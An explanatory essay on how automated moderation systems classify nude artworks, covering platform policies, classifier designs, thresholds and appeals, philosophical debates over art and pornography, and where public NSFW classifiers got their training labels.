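# Automated moderation of art: who defines acceptable content and whose values the classifiers carry

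## How software comes to judge an artwork

Automated content moderation is the use of software to find posts that break an online platform's rules and to remove them, hide them or attach a warning. Social networks such as Facebook, Instagram and Bluesky receive more pictures than their staff could look at, so software checks the uploads and staff review only a fraction. Some uploads are artworks or photographs of artworks, and much art shows what platforms restrict, especially nudity. The software is usually a classifier, which gives an item such as an image a score or a category. A classifier meant to detect explicit images is called a nudity classifier or, often among engineers, an NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier.

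The classifier is one part of a longer process, and people make choices throughout it. For example, a painter might photograph their finished oil painting of a naked woman and post the photograph on Instagram, which, like Facebook, belongs to Meta.

### The rule and the examples

Meta's written policy on *Adult nudity and sexual activity* covers this picture. In November 2026, Meta allowed nudity in "real-world art", such as photographs of paintings and sculptures. If nudity was the focus of the image, Meta showed it only to users aged 18 and over and added a label warning that it may be sensitive. Under this policy, the painting should stay up with an age limit and a label.

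Meta would remove the picture if the painter had photographed the model or painted her on a tablet. The company says it removes sexual imagery by default to stop people sharing images of minors or of adults who did not consent. That is a strong reason to remove photographs and a fair one to remove AI-generated likenesses of real people, but it is harder to see how it applies to an invented figure drawn on a screen. Meta's policy staff chose this rule and could have chosen another. Their *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* standard for ads prohibits nudity even where an ordinary post may show it, with some exceptions for art and health, so a gallery that pays to promote the painting faces a different rule from the painter who posts it. Bluesky, a smaller network, uses different categories. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* that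 its "nudity" label groups life drawing and fine-art nude photography with casual selfies.

To apply a written rule at scale, a platform also needs examples. A classifier learns from examples that each carry a training label, a category such as "violates the rule" or "doesn't violate the rule". *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, by Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta (2025), describes where such labels come from. Policy makers label a few hundred representative examples, which set the standard for correct labels. They then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred more labels a week.

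Whoever picks those first few hundred examples has a lot of say over the painting. If the set contains plenty of pornography and hardly any oil paints, the classifier gets little help in telling the two apart. Everyday moderation adds to the pile, because Meta also trains its technology on each decision its human reviewers make, and a reviewer who wrongly removes a nude painting may be supplying a wrong example. (The developers of public nudity classifiers got their labels elsewhere, in one case from another classifier.)

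### Three kinds of classifier

The oldest of the three designs still in wide use is a neural network trained on labelled images. The network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, software feeds it an image, compares the resulting score with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the score closer to the label. After many repetitions, the network can score new images, typically between 0 and 1. It relies on whatever visual patterns separated the "safe" training images from the "unsafe" ones, and contains no definition of art or pornography. A reclining nude in oils may share many of those patterns with the unsafe images, such as bare skin and a body in the centre of the frame.

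Some commercial classifiers give each image many scores at once. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bluesky sends its images to a classifier from the company Hive, which returns 128 scores per image, including separate scores for sexual activity, male nudity, female nudity and blood. Bluesky chose which categories to use from the set Hive had defined.

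CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, compares images with text. One part turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a phrase. Its developers trained both parts on captioned pictures, adjusting them until each picture's list was similar to its own caption's list and dissimilar to those of other captions. A user can then classify a painting without first collecting labelled examples of nudes, by writing several descriptions and measuring which ones have lists most similar to the painting's.

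Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tried this with ten phrases. Five stood for art, including "Fine Art Nudity" and "Human Form in Art", and five for pornography, including "Obscene Nudity" and "Adult Material". Each phrase counts as a vote, with more weight the closer it lies to the image. Performance improved as the researchers used more phrases, and with all ten the method passed 84.7% of a set of artworks that platforms had censored. The researchers chose the phrases from their own knowledge of the field. Another team's choices could give different results, but outsiders can read the list and dispute it. It is harder to inspect which images lie near the word "obscene", because that depends on the captions people wrote for millions of pictures on the web.

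A vision-language model takes images and text together, so a platform can give it the written policy itself. In the set-up that Liu and colleagues described, the input combines an instruction, the policy text and the post. Their example also includes account details such as the biography, stated country and follower count. The model generates some reasoning, then an answer of violation or no violation with a probability. As Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Policy-as-Prompt*, this is attractive in practice because staff can change what the system enforces by editing the text. For the painter, this means the words "real-world art" can directly affect the result, which they cannot do in a network that has only ever received images.

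The wording of the policy greatly affects what the models flag. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules to bare definitions of each category, the models flagged roughly half as many posts. Even when a model reaches the correct label, it may have relied on superficial cues instead of applying the policy, as Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argued in *RuleSafe-VL*.

### The threshold and the errors it trades

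None of these designs produces a decision until someone sets a threshold, the score at which the system acts. Meta does not publish the threshold that would apply to the painting, but Bluesky's thresholds are public. Its software attaches the label "porn" when Hive's score for sexual activity reaches 0.90, and "self-harm" when the score for that category reaches 0.96. Bluesky could have set the first threshold at 0.80, in which case a picture that scores 0.89 for sexual activity would also be labeled "porn". Majumdar and colleagues call such fixed values potentially arbitrary.

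Suppose a platform tests its classifier on 100 pictures: 20 pornographic photographs, which its rule forbids, and 80 photographs of nude paintings, which its rule allows. With the threshold at 0.80, the classifier flags 24 pictures: 16 pornographic photographs and 8 paintings.

The 8 paintings are false positives, items flagged although they are acceptable by the test's standard. The 4 pornographic photographs that got through are false negatives, items passed although they are forbidden by that standard. Recall is the share of forbidden items that the classifier flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are forbidden, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Researchers also report the false positive rate, the share of acceptable items flagged, here 8 of 80, or 10%.

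| Threshold | Forbidden photographs flagged | False negatives | False positives (paintings) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 19 | 1 | 24 | 95% | 44% |
| 0.80 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 80% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 83% |

All three rows use the same classifier. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 catches three more pornographic photographs but also blocks sixteen more paintings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed photograph is compared with a blocked painting. Engineering can't settle that question, but engineers have to assume an answer. Liu and colleagues set their threshold to meet targets for precision and recall, or for the relative weight of the two errors.

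Precision also depends on what people upload. If the test included 800 paintings instead of 80, with the threshold still at 0.80, the classifier would flag 80 of them. Recall would stay at 80%, but precision would drop to 17%. The reverse case is more worrying for artists, because on a network where nude paintings are rare, a classifier can flag a tenth of them while barely lowering its overall precision.

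Real systems balance precision and recall very differently. Majumdar and colleagues tested moderation for all kinds of harm on a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts. Bluesky's own system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12, while Google's Gemini 3.5, given the full written policy, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67.

Changing the threshold can have less effect with vision-language models. Liu and colleagues found that a model that writes out its reasoning first tends to give probabilities near 0 or 1, because the reasoning already contains the conclusion. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 then changes few outcomes. To restore some intermediate scores, they ran the model several times on the same post and combined the results.

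### What happens to a flagged picture

Meta (2022) says that one model predicts whether a post violates a policy, and separate enforcement technology determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. Employees design both systems, and could send every probable painting to a reviewer if they were willing to pay for the reviewers. According to The Art Newspaper (2020), when Instagram finds a picture unacceptable, it may show it to fewer people, blur it and label it "sensitive", or delete it and perhaps ban the account.

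When Meta removes a Facebook post, it can also give the account a strike. For most violations, one strike brings a warning, two to six bring temporary limits on particular features, seven bring a one-day ban on posting, and ten or more bring a thirty-day ban. Meta disables accounts that keep breaking the rules after repeated warnings. These escalating penalties suit deliberate rule-breakers better than painters of nudes, who risk a false positive with every new painting they post. At the 10% rate in the invented example, a series of fifty permitted paintings would bring about five strikes if Meta removed each one flagged and nobody appealed.

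Reduced reach, which users call shadow-banning, is less visible. According to Gillespie's *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, the post remains available to anyone who finds it directly, but the platform limits how much it appears in recommendations, search results and feeds. Instagram's separate and stricter Recommendation Guidelines, as they stood in 2024, covered posts that Instagram permits but may decline to recommend, including anything that "may be sexually explicit or suggestive", with people in see-through clothing as the example. A painting can pass the nudity policy but fail this one, in which case the painter's followers may still see it while strangers don't.

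Since 2023, Instagram users have been able to check for and contest such limits in a part of the settings called Account Status. *‘Sexy jail’ and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) surveyed 100 people who post pole dancing, a group that Instagram had once apologised to for demoting its hashtags. When asked whether the chance to appeal had improved their experience, 72% said no and 6% said yes. The survey recruited respondents through a personal account and a clothing brand's followers, so the figures may overstate discontent among users at large. However, several respondents described in detail how Instagram had cleared a video on appeal and later flagged it again.

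### Review and appeal

A person may eventually review the painting, but the painter can't count on it. Meta ranks posts for human review by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. A painting that has a few hundred viewers and won't hurt anyone will probably rank low on harm and spread, even if the classifier got it wrong. Meta could instead rank posts by the likelihood of a mistaken removal, but posts that could do more harm would then wait longer. If the painting does reach a reviewer, it may come with extra context. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, the reviewer can pass a hard case to specialists in the policy.

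The painter can also appeal. If Meta finds that the post followed its standards, it restores the post and cancels the strike. It is less clear than before whether a person or software makes that decision. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, Meta announced a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever the software consistently outperforms its existing systems in tests. Meta said that people would still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. It also said that users could still appeal decisions about single posts, but did not say who would decide those appeals.

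### Classifier error and rule error

Suppose Meta's system deletes the photograph of the oil painting. The policy allows the picture with an age limit and a label, so the deletion is a classifier error, meaning a decision that departs from the platform's written rule. Quartz reported in *Instagram will demote “inappropriate content”* (2019) that Instagram permitted nudity in paintings and sculptures but censored some of those posts anyway. Meta can correct such an error without changing its policy by adding nude paintings to the training examples, raising the threshold, sending more cases to reviewers or granting the appeal.

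If the painter draws the same woman in the same pose on a tablet and posts the file, the drawing counts as digital imagery under Meta's policy, and Meta removes it if her nipples are visible. The classifier that flags it has worked as intended. Someone who thinks the drawing deserves the same treatment as the canvas is alleging a rule error, a decision that follows the written rule when the rule is wrong. Better training makes this problem worse, because a more accurate classifier catches more drawings. An appeal is also little use, because Meta restores posts that complied with its standards and the drawing did not. The people who write the policy would have to change it, and they would first have to agree that it is mistaken.

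It can be hard to tell from outside whether a suspension results from a classifier error or from the rule itself. The Fuller Project reported on Sam Atalanta, a Dutch artist whose account, The Vulva Gallery, had about 730,000 followers when Instagram suspended it. The Fuller Project regards the cartoon-like illustrations as plainly within Meta's exceptions for art and education, which would make the suspension a classifier error. But the rule itself could have led to the suspension if Meta classed the illustrations as digital imagery and saw no educational purpose in them. Instagram told Atalanta only that there had been "too much activity" that didn't follow its guidelines.

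## Art, pornography and what would make a label correct

Riccio and colleagues gave CLIP phrases that each stood for either art or pornography, so their method cannot record a picture as both. Philosophers disagree about whether a picture can be both, and the answer affects which labels count as wrong.

### Levinson's argument and the replies to it

The American philosopher Jerrold Levinson made the best-known case against the possibility in *Erotic Art and Pornographic Pictures* (2005). His argument turns on how a picture's maker wants people to look at it. Someone can look straight through a photograph to the person it shows and ignore the photograph itself, which Levinson calls treating the image as transparent. Someone who also attends to the brushwork, the line or the cropping treats it as partly opaque. Maes (2011), in *Art or Porn*, quotes the argument in six steps, which run roughly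 as follows:

1. Erotic art consists of images that aim centrally at one kind of response.
2. Pornography consists of images that aim centrally at another kind.
3. The response to erotic art essentially involves attention to form and medium, so viewers treat the image as partly opaque.
4. The response to pornography essentially excludes that attention, so viewers treat the image as wholly transparent.
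5. The two responses are incompatible.
6. Therefore nothing can be both erotic art and pornography, or at least nobody can coherently intend it as both.

On Levinson's view, a pornographic picture should show its subject vividly and then "get out of the way" of arousal, by which he means the bodily state that precedes sexual release. He allows that erotic art may stimulate sexual thoughts and feelings, which he distinguishes from arousal. Maes, in *Who Says Pornography Can't Be Art?*, doubts that the two can be separated so neatly, since sexual thoughts usually bring arousal with them.

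Earlier philosophers were stricter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Erotic Art*, Immanuel Kant held in 1790 that a pure judgement of beauty rests on a pleasure that neither depends on desire nor produces it. Arthur Schopenhauer later condemned nudes whose poses excite lust, and likewise objected to Dutch still lifes of oysters and herrings because they make the viewer hungry.

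Maes argues that a work can be both art and pornography even if the two call for incompatible responses. A maker can seek the two responses at different moments, from different viewers or in different parts of a work, although nobody can treat the same part of a picture as transparent and opaque at the same moment. The film *The Maltese Falcon* (1941) contains a seven-minute shot that most people don't notice because they are absorbed in the story. On a second viewing they can admire how the director did it. A sufficiently skilled pornographer could hope to get both responses in the same way.

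Levinson's premises have problems too. Maes's *Art and Pornography* (2009) observes that people asked to put a finger on the nose of someone in a postcard or a pornographic picture touch the surface and don't try to reach through it. They must therefore be aware that it is a picture. Levinson can't easily reply that this awareness falls short of attention, because elsewhere he treats awareness of a surface as a degree of attention to it.

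Levinson's hardest case is the Austrian artist Egon Schiele, who drew many of his sexual pictures expressly to arouse male patrons. Levinson suggests either classing the drawings as pornography that happens to be unusually rewarding to look at, or crediting Schiele with an artistic intention as strong as the pornographic one. Maes points out that art historians would reject the first option, and that the second allows artistic and pornographic intentions to combine, which Levinson's argument was supposed to rule out. Maes's objection seems right, and it limits Levinson's claim to most pornography instead of all of it.

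The philosopher Christy Mag Uidhir argued in 2009 that pornography cannot be art, because pornography succeeds if it arouses its audience by any means, while art that aims to arouse succeeds only if it does so in a particular manner. Maes answers that a work which arouses people in the prescribed manner has also aroused them, so it meets both conditions. Mag Uidhir's reasoning would also imply that no salt cellar can be art, not even the magnificent one by the Renaissance goldsmith Benvenuto Cellini. Fokt (2012), in *Pornographic art*, started from definitions of art instead and concluded that, under any modern definition, at least some pornography is art.

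### Explicit works that people admire

Writers have proposed other ways to distinguish art from pornography, which Maes groups under content, morality, artistic quality and the response a work is meant to elicit.

Content matters most for software because a classifier that receives only an image has little else to judge by. The British philosopher Roger Scruton held that erotic art directs attention to the face, and his standard example was Titian's *Venus of Urbino*. By that measure, Katsushika Hokusai's famous print of a fisherwoman embraced by an octopus would count as pornography. The print is an example of shunga, sexually explicit Japanese woodblock prints that were made for brothels and private bedrooms and often designed by leading artists.

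The moral contrast, that pornography degrades or objectifies people and art doesn't, has exceptions on both sides. The artist Hans Bellmer made explicit works that, in Maes's view, unmistakably objectify women. The Swedish film collection *Dirty Diaries*, which its makers call feminist pornography, avoids the exploitation that critics object to. A picture of abuse can also be a protest against abuse, so the philosopher Helen Longino counted degrading material as pornography only if it endorses the degradation. A classifier would struggle to find that endorsement in a single image.

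A third group of critics finds pornography too formulaic to be art. *Lost Girls*, a graphic novel by Alan Moore and Melinda Gebbie, has explicit sex scenes on almost every page, yet the critic Douglas Wolk called it "beautiful, literary and moving" as well as bluntly pornographic. Following a formula also isn't always a fault. Maes observes that Canterbury Cathedral has all the standard features of Gothic architecture and is no worse for it.

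Scruton thought that a work of art has an aesthetic defect if it arouses the viewer. According to the critic Arthur Danto, the photographer Robert Mapplethorpe set out to make pictures that were art and were also as arousing as those in pornographic magazines. Danto thought he had succeeded.

The contrasts still describe typical cases well, as Maes acknowledges when he compares Rembrandt's painting of Bathsheba at her bath with *Hustler* magazine. Works that are both art and pornography make up a tiny part of all pornography. A classifier that learned the typical differences could therefore label most pictures sensibly but repeatedly mislabel shunga and Schiele's work.

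### Looking outside the picture

Maes suggests that a pornographic representation is one whose maker intends to arouse an audience by directing its attention to explicit content. Rea, in *What Is Pornography?*, defines pornography by its use, counting something as pornography if it is reasonable to believe that most of its intended audience will treat it as pornography. This helps to explain why a nude in *Life* magazine and a nude in *Hustler* can belong to different categories. Applying either definition requires evidence from outside the picture.

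For *Nudity and Framing* (2001), the sociologist Beth Eck showed ordinary viewers a range of nude images and asked how they understood them. The viewers sorted the images into art, pornography and information based on context, such as whether a picture seemed to belong in a museum, a men's magazine or a textbook. They found pictures with conflicting cues hard to classify.

People may not reach their judgements in the way they explain them in interviews, but experimental evidence suggests that context changes the response itself. Goetz, Bernhardt and colleagues (2025) found that people reported being more surprised by pictures labelled "art" and understanding them less. The researchers suggest that viewers were slower to apply their usual categories. Participants also rated the pictures as more beautiful with the label, and more beautiful still in a gallery.

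A social network removes much of this context. Instagram displays the Hokusai in the same frame as a holiday snapshot, and a classifier may receive only the pixels. The account details that Liu and colleagues gave their model restore a little of the context, since they might show that a museum posted the print, though not why Hokusai made it.

### The Miller test, limb by limb

American courts face a similar sorting problem but have far more information. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the conviction of a man who had mailed five unsolicited advertising brochures to a restaurant in Newport Beach. The manager and his mother opened the envelope, found explicit drawings and photographs of group sex, and complained to the police. The Court ruled five to four that a state may punish a work as obscene only if it meets all three parts of a new test. The test restricts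 governments but not platforms, which can and do ban much more.

Under the first limb, a jury asks whether the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to the "prurient interest". California's statute explained this as a shameful or morbid interest in nudity, sex or excretion. Jurors need the entire work to decide this, and a classifier that receives one page of *Lost Girls* doesn't have it. They also need to know which community's standards apply and what people there think. The Court refused to impose a national standard because it saw no reason why Maine or Mississippi should have to accept what Las Vegas or New York tolerates. At the trial, the state's expert on Californian standards was a police officer who had carried out a statewide survey. An image file doesn't show which community's standards apply or what they are, and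 a single upload can reach people in both Mississippi and Las Vegas.

An image classifier comes closest to being able to apply the second limb. The work must depict or describe, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines. The Court's examples include real or simulated sex acts, masturbation and "lewd exhibition of the genitals". Nudity as such isn't among them, so an ordinary painted nude falls outside the test, whereas Meta would remove a digital drawing for a visible nipple. Software could learn to detect most of the listed acts, but it would still need the text of the state's law, and whether the treatment is patently offensive again depends on local opinion.

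The last part of the test is met if the work, taken as a whole, lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. To decide this, a jury may want to know who made the work, what tradition it comes from and what knowledgeable people think of it. The Court said that the Constitution protects works of serious value whether or not most people approve of their ideas. It also noted, quoting an earlier decision, that a line from Voltaire on the flyleaf won't redeem an otherwise obscene book. Presumably the words "fine art" in a caption wouldn't redeem an otherwise obscene work either.

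This part of the test also lets a court avoid Levinson's question. Jurors could find *Lost Girls* arousing, explicit and offensive and still acquit its publisher because the book has serious artistic value, without having to choose between calling it art and calling it pornography.

The Court accepted that different juries may reach different conclusions about the same material and didn't consider this a violation of anyone's rights. Justice William Brennan, who had written the Court's leading opinion on obscenity in 1957, dissented because he had come to believe that no formula could adequately separate obscenity from protected expression. The majority replied that the law has never required perfect precision, and that without regulation, hard-core pornography would be open to children and passers-by.

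Courts can accept that two juries disagree, but a company that advertises a classifier as 95% accurate needs a single right answer for every picture in its test. A tester can easily supply one by assuming, for instance, that all artworks are safe, but justifying the answer is harder.

### Four accounts of a correct label

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of Schiele's *Woman with Black Stockings* (1913) as "porn". Whether this is a mistake depends on what would make the label correct.

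A label could be called correct when it conforms to a written rule. "Misclassified" then means the same as classifier error, whatever anyone thinks of Schiele, and outsiders can check for such errors if the platform publishes the rule. A foolish rule would make foolish labels correct, though critics could still allege a rule error. A more serious difficulty is that rules contain words like "art" and "sexual". Someone has to decide whether the drawing is art before applying the rule, and a further rule defining art would contain disputed words of its own. This definition of correctness also doesn't apply to a classifier with no written rule behind it.

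A platform could settle the disputed words by asking people. A label would then be correct if it matched what a given community thinks, as in the first part of the *Miller* test, and an image would be "misclassified" if most members would have chosen a different label. This makes sense for warning labels, which are partly predictions of how viewers will react. It also makes a label's correctness depend on place and date. Édouard Manet's *Olympia*, a painting of a naked prostitute, caused outrage when it was shown in Paris in the 1860s, so a classifier that called it indecent might have been right then and be wrong now.

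Some people will accept that. They should find it harder to accept that a minority whose pictures the majority finds indecent can't, on this account, even say that the majority is mistaken. The make-up of the group also matters a great deal. *The psychology behind why some people want to censor classic nude art* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports research by Kim Awa and colleagues, who found that people's moral values shape how they judge paintings of nudes. Two panels could therefore produce different "correct" labels for the same paintings because they had different members.

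In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume based the standard of taste on the joint verdict of good critics rather than majority opinion. Such critics have good sense and fine perception, have practised and compared many works, and are free of prejudice. He used a story from *Don Quixote* to show how a few people can be right when most disagree with them. Two men taste wine from a barrel, and one detects a hint of leather, the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

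On this account, calling the Schiele "misclassified" means that judges of this kind would reject its label. A platform could approximate such judges with a panel of curators and historians of erotic art. The account handles *Olympia* better because it allows that the indignant Parisians were wrong at the time.

It is hard to choose who should judge whether a label is correct. Hume thought it a question of fact whether someone is a good critic, but no physical test can show whether a curator or an offended parent sees a drawing correctly. If the platform picks judges because they admire Schiele, it has decided the case in advance. Maes raises a related problem with Levinson, who often appeals to an "appropriate" audience without saying how much that audience has to know. Hume also conceded that differences of temperament, era and country can lead good critics to disagree without any of them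 being at fault.

*A Lady on the Street but a Freak in the Bed* (Eaton, 2018) traces the distinction between erotic art and pornography in sixteenth-century Italy to class, and argues that the need for a category of illicit images arose just as print culture began. If this is right, a panel of art experts might apply an old class distinction while believing they were recognising quality.

Critics could also agree that Schiele drew superbly without showing that the label "porn" is false, since a superb drawing can be pornographic. Whether the label is correct may instead depend on a fact about the work that holds whatever anyone thinks of it, such as the intention in Maes's definition. Schiele made many of his sexual drawings to arouse, and Maes includes *Woman with Black Stockings* among his examples of pornographic art, so on this account the classifier was probably right. A misclassification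 would be an error about the work's history, and a label could be accurate even if it outraged museum visitors.

The correct label can depend on what the maker intended, which may not be visible in the picture. An anatomist and a pornographer could take identical photographs that deserve different labels, and a classifier could not tell them apart however many images it was trained on. For old or anonymous works, nobody may know the maker's intention. Even when it is certain, it doesn't settle who should see the picture. The engineers' term, "not safe for work", refers to where someone is looking, and a Schiele that would be inappropriate on a screen in a bank may be part of someone's work in a museum.

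## Where public nudity classifiers got their labels

To train a nudity classifier, someone must first decide which example images count as explicit. Large platforms publish neither their classifiers nor their training images, so researchers mostly study a few classifiers that are free to download. These classifiers also matter because developers build them into apps and use them to select training images for image generators.

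### Yahoo's editors

In September 2016, Yahoo released OpenNSFW, a neural network that scores images for pornography. In the notes to the code, *open nsfw*, Jay Mahadeokar and colleagues described the training images as "editorially labelled", which presumably means that people at Yahoo sorted them by hand. The Register (2016) reported that Yahoo released neither the images nor other details "due to the nature of the data". That is a good reason to keep strangers' nude photographs private, but a weaker one for withholding whatever instructions the editors had.

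Yahoo's engineers called the definition of NSFW subjective, restricted the model to pornographic images, and said it didn't address sketches or cartoons. They advised developers to build a test set that matched their own idea of what is safe, then choose a threshold to suit it. A threshold determines how many images a developer blocks, but the images' ranking still comes from Yahoo. If Yahoo's editors labeled nude paintings NSFW and bikini photographs safe, a developer who wants the opposite can't get it by changing the threshold.

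Yahoo no longer develops the model, but *Open-NSFW 2* reimplements it in newer software, and Wolfram's *NSFWImage*, a classifier built into the company's programming language, is based on it. People who use either one rely on decisions that unnamed editors made in 2016 or earlier.

### NudeNet and borrowed labels

NudeNet, from the developer group notAI-tech, may have inherited those decisions indirectly. According to Riccio and colleagues, its makers first trained it on 160,000 images that Yahoo's model had labelled, then on images of their own.

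If Yahoo's editors had labeled photographs of life-drawing models NSFW, Yahoo's network would have learned to give such pictures high NSFW scores. When NudeNet's makers ran that network over 160,000 new images, it would have marked the life models among them as unsafe, and NudeNet would have learned to reproduce those labels. Yahoo's outright mistakes would have carried over to NudeNet in the same way. The second round of training could correct some of this, but only where the new images included similar pictures with different labels. Since nobody outside Yahoo has seen the original labels, nobody can check how many of its editors' judgments and mistakes remain in NudeNet.

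The evidence for Yahoo's part in this is weak. *UnsafeBench* (2024) also reports about 160,000 automatically labelled images for the classifier, but the developers' own notes, notAI-tech's *NudeNet*, give that figure for a companion program that locates body parts. The notes mention heat maps from a classifier but don't name Yahoo. Either way, software supplied a large share of the labels.

The companion program, known as the detector, distinguishes exposed female breasts from exposed male ones. It once also had a category for feet that are "provocative, but covered", so someone had to decide when covered feet were provocative, or write software to decide it.

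NudeNet's makers published their classifier's training data, which let outsiders examine it. The dataset contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. According to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, nearly 680 of them were known or suspected abuse images, or other harmful images, of minors. Because the dataset was public, people had been able to download those images since June 2019. The charity also found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it.

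### A dating app's examples

Bumble, a dating company, trained its Private Detector to blur unsolicited nude pictures in chats so that recipients can choose whether to look. The training images came from Bumble's own apps, where about 0.1% of users send lewd pictures. Staff included pictures of arms and legs among the safe examples so that the classifier wouldn't flag ordinary skin. Bumble reports an accuracy above 98%, measured against its own labels. It released the code and the trained model but not the images.

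These choices make sense for a dating app. A picture in a chat is offensive largely because nobody asked for it, and the recipient can undo a mistaken blur with one tap. If a social network used the same model to delete posts, a painter could lose a post and receive a strike by mistake. A collection of dating-app pictures also probably contains few oil paintings for the model to learn from.

### Labels from Reddit forums

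In January 2019, Alexander Kim, a data scientist in Montréal, published scripts that download images from the web and sort them into five folders. As alex000kim (2019), in *NSFW Data Scraper*, he described the categories as "loosely defined":

- "porn": pornographic images
- "hentai": pornographic anime and comics, and also other pornographic drawings
- "sexy": sexually explicit images that aren't pornography, such as nude photos, *Playboy* and bikinis
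- "neutral": safe pictures of everyday things and people
- "drawings": safe drawings, including anime

When Synced (2019) reported the release, the examples of "sexy" also included beach volleyball, which is missing from a later copy of Kim's notes.

Most of the images came from subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, and each image took the category of its forum. A label therefore records where somebody posted a picture and how Kim classified that forum, not anyone's judgement of the picture itself. There is no category for art, so one of Schiele's nudes would have to be labelled as either a safe drawing or hentai.

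The developer Gant Laborde used these folders to train the best-known five-category classifier. He liked Reddit as a source because forum members partly police what gets posted there. With 300,000 images, he couldn't check every label, so he looked at the pictures that the trained model classified differently from their labels. This method can find misfiled pictures, but not a bias that the labels and the model share. Members of the public found such a bias after he put a demonstration online. The model was, in his words, "overly sensitive to females", and he spent several weeks retraining it with new images. He also supposed that recall matters more than precision for this kind of software.

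The categories spread, and *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (2023) lists almost the same five for LSPD, a research dataset from 2022. But people who use the same categories don't always agree on which are unsafe. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, counted an image as NSFW only if its "porn" score exceeded 0.7. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes huge collections of links to captioned web images, also counted "sexy" as NSFW. A bikini photograph correctly labelled "sexy" would therefore be NSFW only under LAION's scheme.

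### LAION's detector

LAION wanted to tag the pornography in its largest collection without relying on commercial software. *LAION-5B* (2022) explains that LAION's researchers searched an earlier collection for images that CLIP placed close to keywords for the same five categories. CLIP therefore did most of the labelling, using what it had learned from captions. The researchers collected about 682,000 training images this way, and people checked only the separate test set.

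The researchers also added safe images from WikiArt, an online art collection, to the "drawing" category. This could help a classifier recognise that a painting isn't pornography, but it is unclear whether these images included nudes. If the researchers counted only clothed figures and landscapes as safe, the classifier would have learned very little about painted nudes.

LAION later moved to a simpler detector, a small network that receives CLIP's list of numbers for an image instead of the image itself. Leu and colleagues put its training set at about 242,000 images and note that LAION didn't specify how it chose them. If CLIP was also used to label those images as pornographic or not, both the labels and the detector's only information about each image came from CLIP, so training would have had little chance of correcting CLIP's mistakes.

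### Seventeen unpublished concepts

The version of the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 that the company Hugging Face distributes includes a safety checker that has no training labels. The checker uses CLIP to compare each generated picture with 17 NSFW concepts stored as lists of numbers. If the picture is similar enough to any of them, the user receives a black image instead.

The standard therefore depends on which concepts were chosen and how closely an image must match one to be blocked. The makers included the 17 lists of numbers that represent the concepts but, as Leu and colleagues point out, didn't reveal the concepts themselves. Secrecy may make the checker harder to evade, but it also prevents people from arguing about the standard. A user who asks for a reclining nude in the manner of Titian and gets a black rectangle can't see which concept the image matched, and so can't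 object to it.

The design's second drawback for art is that, unlike the method of Riccio and colleagues, it has no artistic phrases to weigh against the pornographic ones. One pornographic match is enough to flag a picture, however closely the picture resembles an oil painting.

### What filtering removes from image generators

Developers still use these classifiers in 2026 to decide which images a generator will learn from. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier*, part of the company's software for preparing image datasets, loads LAION's detector. NVIDIA recommends reviewing a sample of scores before choosing a threshold.

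*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of faster image generators, retrained a generator on images from LAION-Pop, a selection from LAION's main collection, keeping only those with an NSFW score below 0.2. More than 90% of the images passed. The paper rightly calls this threshold conservative, since Leu and colleagues used 0.7 when they tested LAION's detector. Ambiguous pictures, likely including nude paintings, are probably overrepresented among images scoring between 0.2 and 0.7.

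Filtering training data is important because it can remove illegal material. Stanford researchers found more than a thousand child abuse images in LAION-5B in 2023, and missing one of those is far worse than wrongly removing a Titian painting. But a generator can't learn from images that a filter removes. OpenAI once released a version of its generator GLIDE that couldn't draw people because all images of them had been removed from its training data. A nudity filter should have a similar but milder effect. A generator that has seen few nudes may be poor at anatomy and may give its users a version of art history without nudes. Leu and colleagues found that the classifiers wrongly flag women more often than men, even in everyday activities, so filtering could also reduce the number of ordinary pictures of women in the training data.

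An artist can notice that a post has disappeared and appeal, but nobody is notified when a filter drops a painting from a training set. Some artists would be glad to be left out.

Researchers also use nudity classifiers to test the finished generators. *Haste Makes Waste?* used NudeNet's detector and counted an image as unsafe if it contained, among other things, an exposed female breast, but an exposed male chest didn't count. A generator that could paint a convincing *Venus of Urbino* would therefore score as less safe than one that couldn't.

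### Assumptions about sex and gender

Gehl, Moyer-Horner and Yeo (2017) reviewed computer-vision papers on detecting pornography in *Training Computers to See Internet Pornography*. They concluded that researchers commonly assumed that pornography means pictures of naked women, that sexuality largely consists of men looking at them, and that pornographic bodies have predictable shapes, sizes and textures.

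The last assumption is easiest to see in the oldest methods, which measured the share of skin-coloured pixels in an image. Riccio and colleagues note that such software could misclassify people in bikinis, especially people with larger bodies, who show more skin. Neural networks can learn something similar without a programmer specifying a ratio, if most of their pornographic examples show women and most of their safe ones don't.

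The review predates most of the classifiers described here, so it is evidence about the tradition they came from, not about the models themselves. Bumble's classifier may be an exception. It was trained on pictures that people sent in chats, and since the victims of this harassment are mostly women, its pornographic examples probably include many men.

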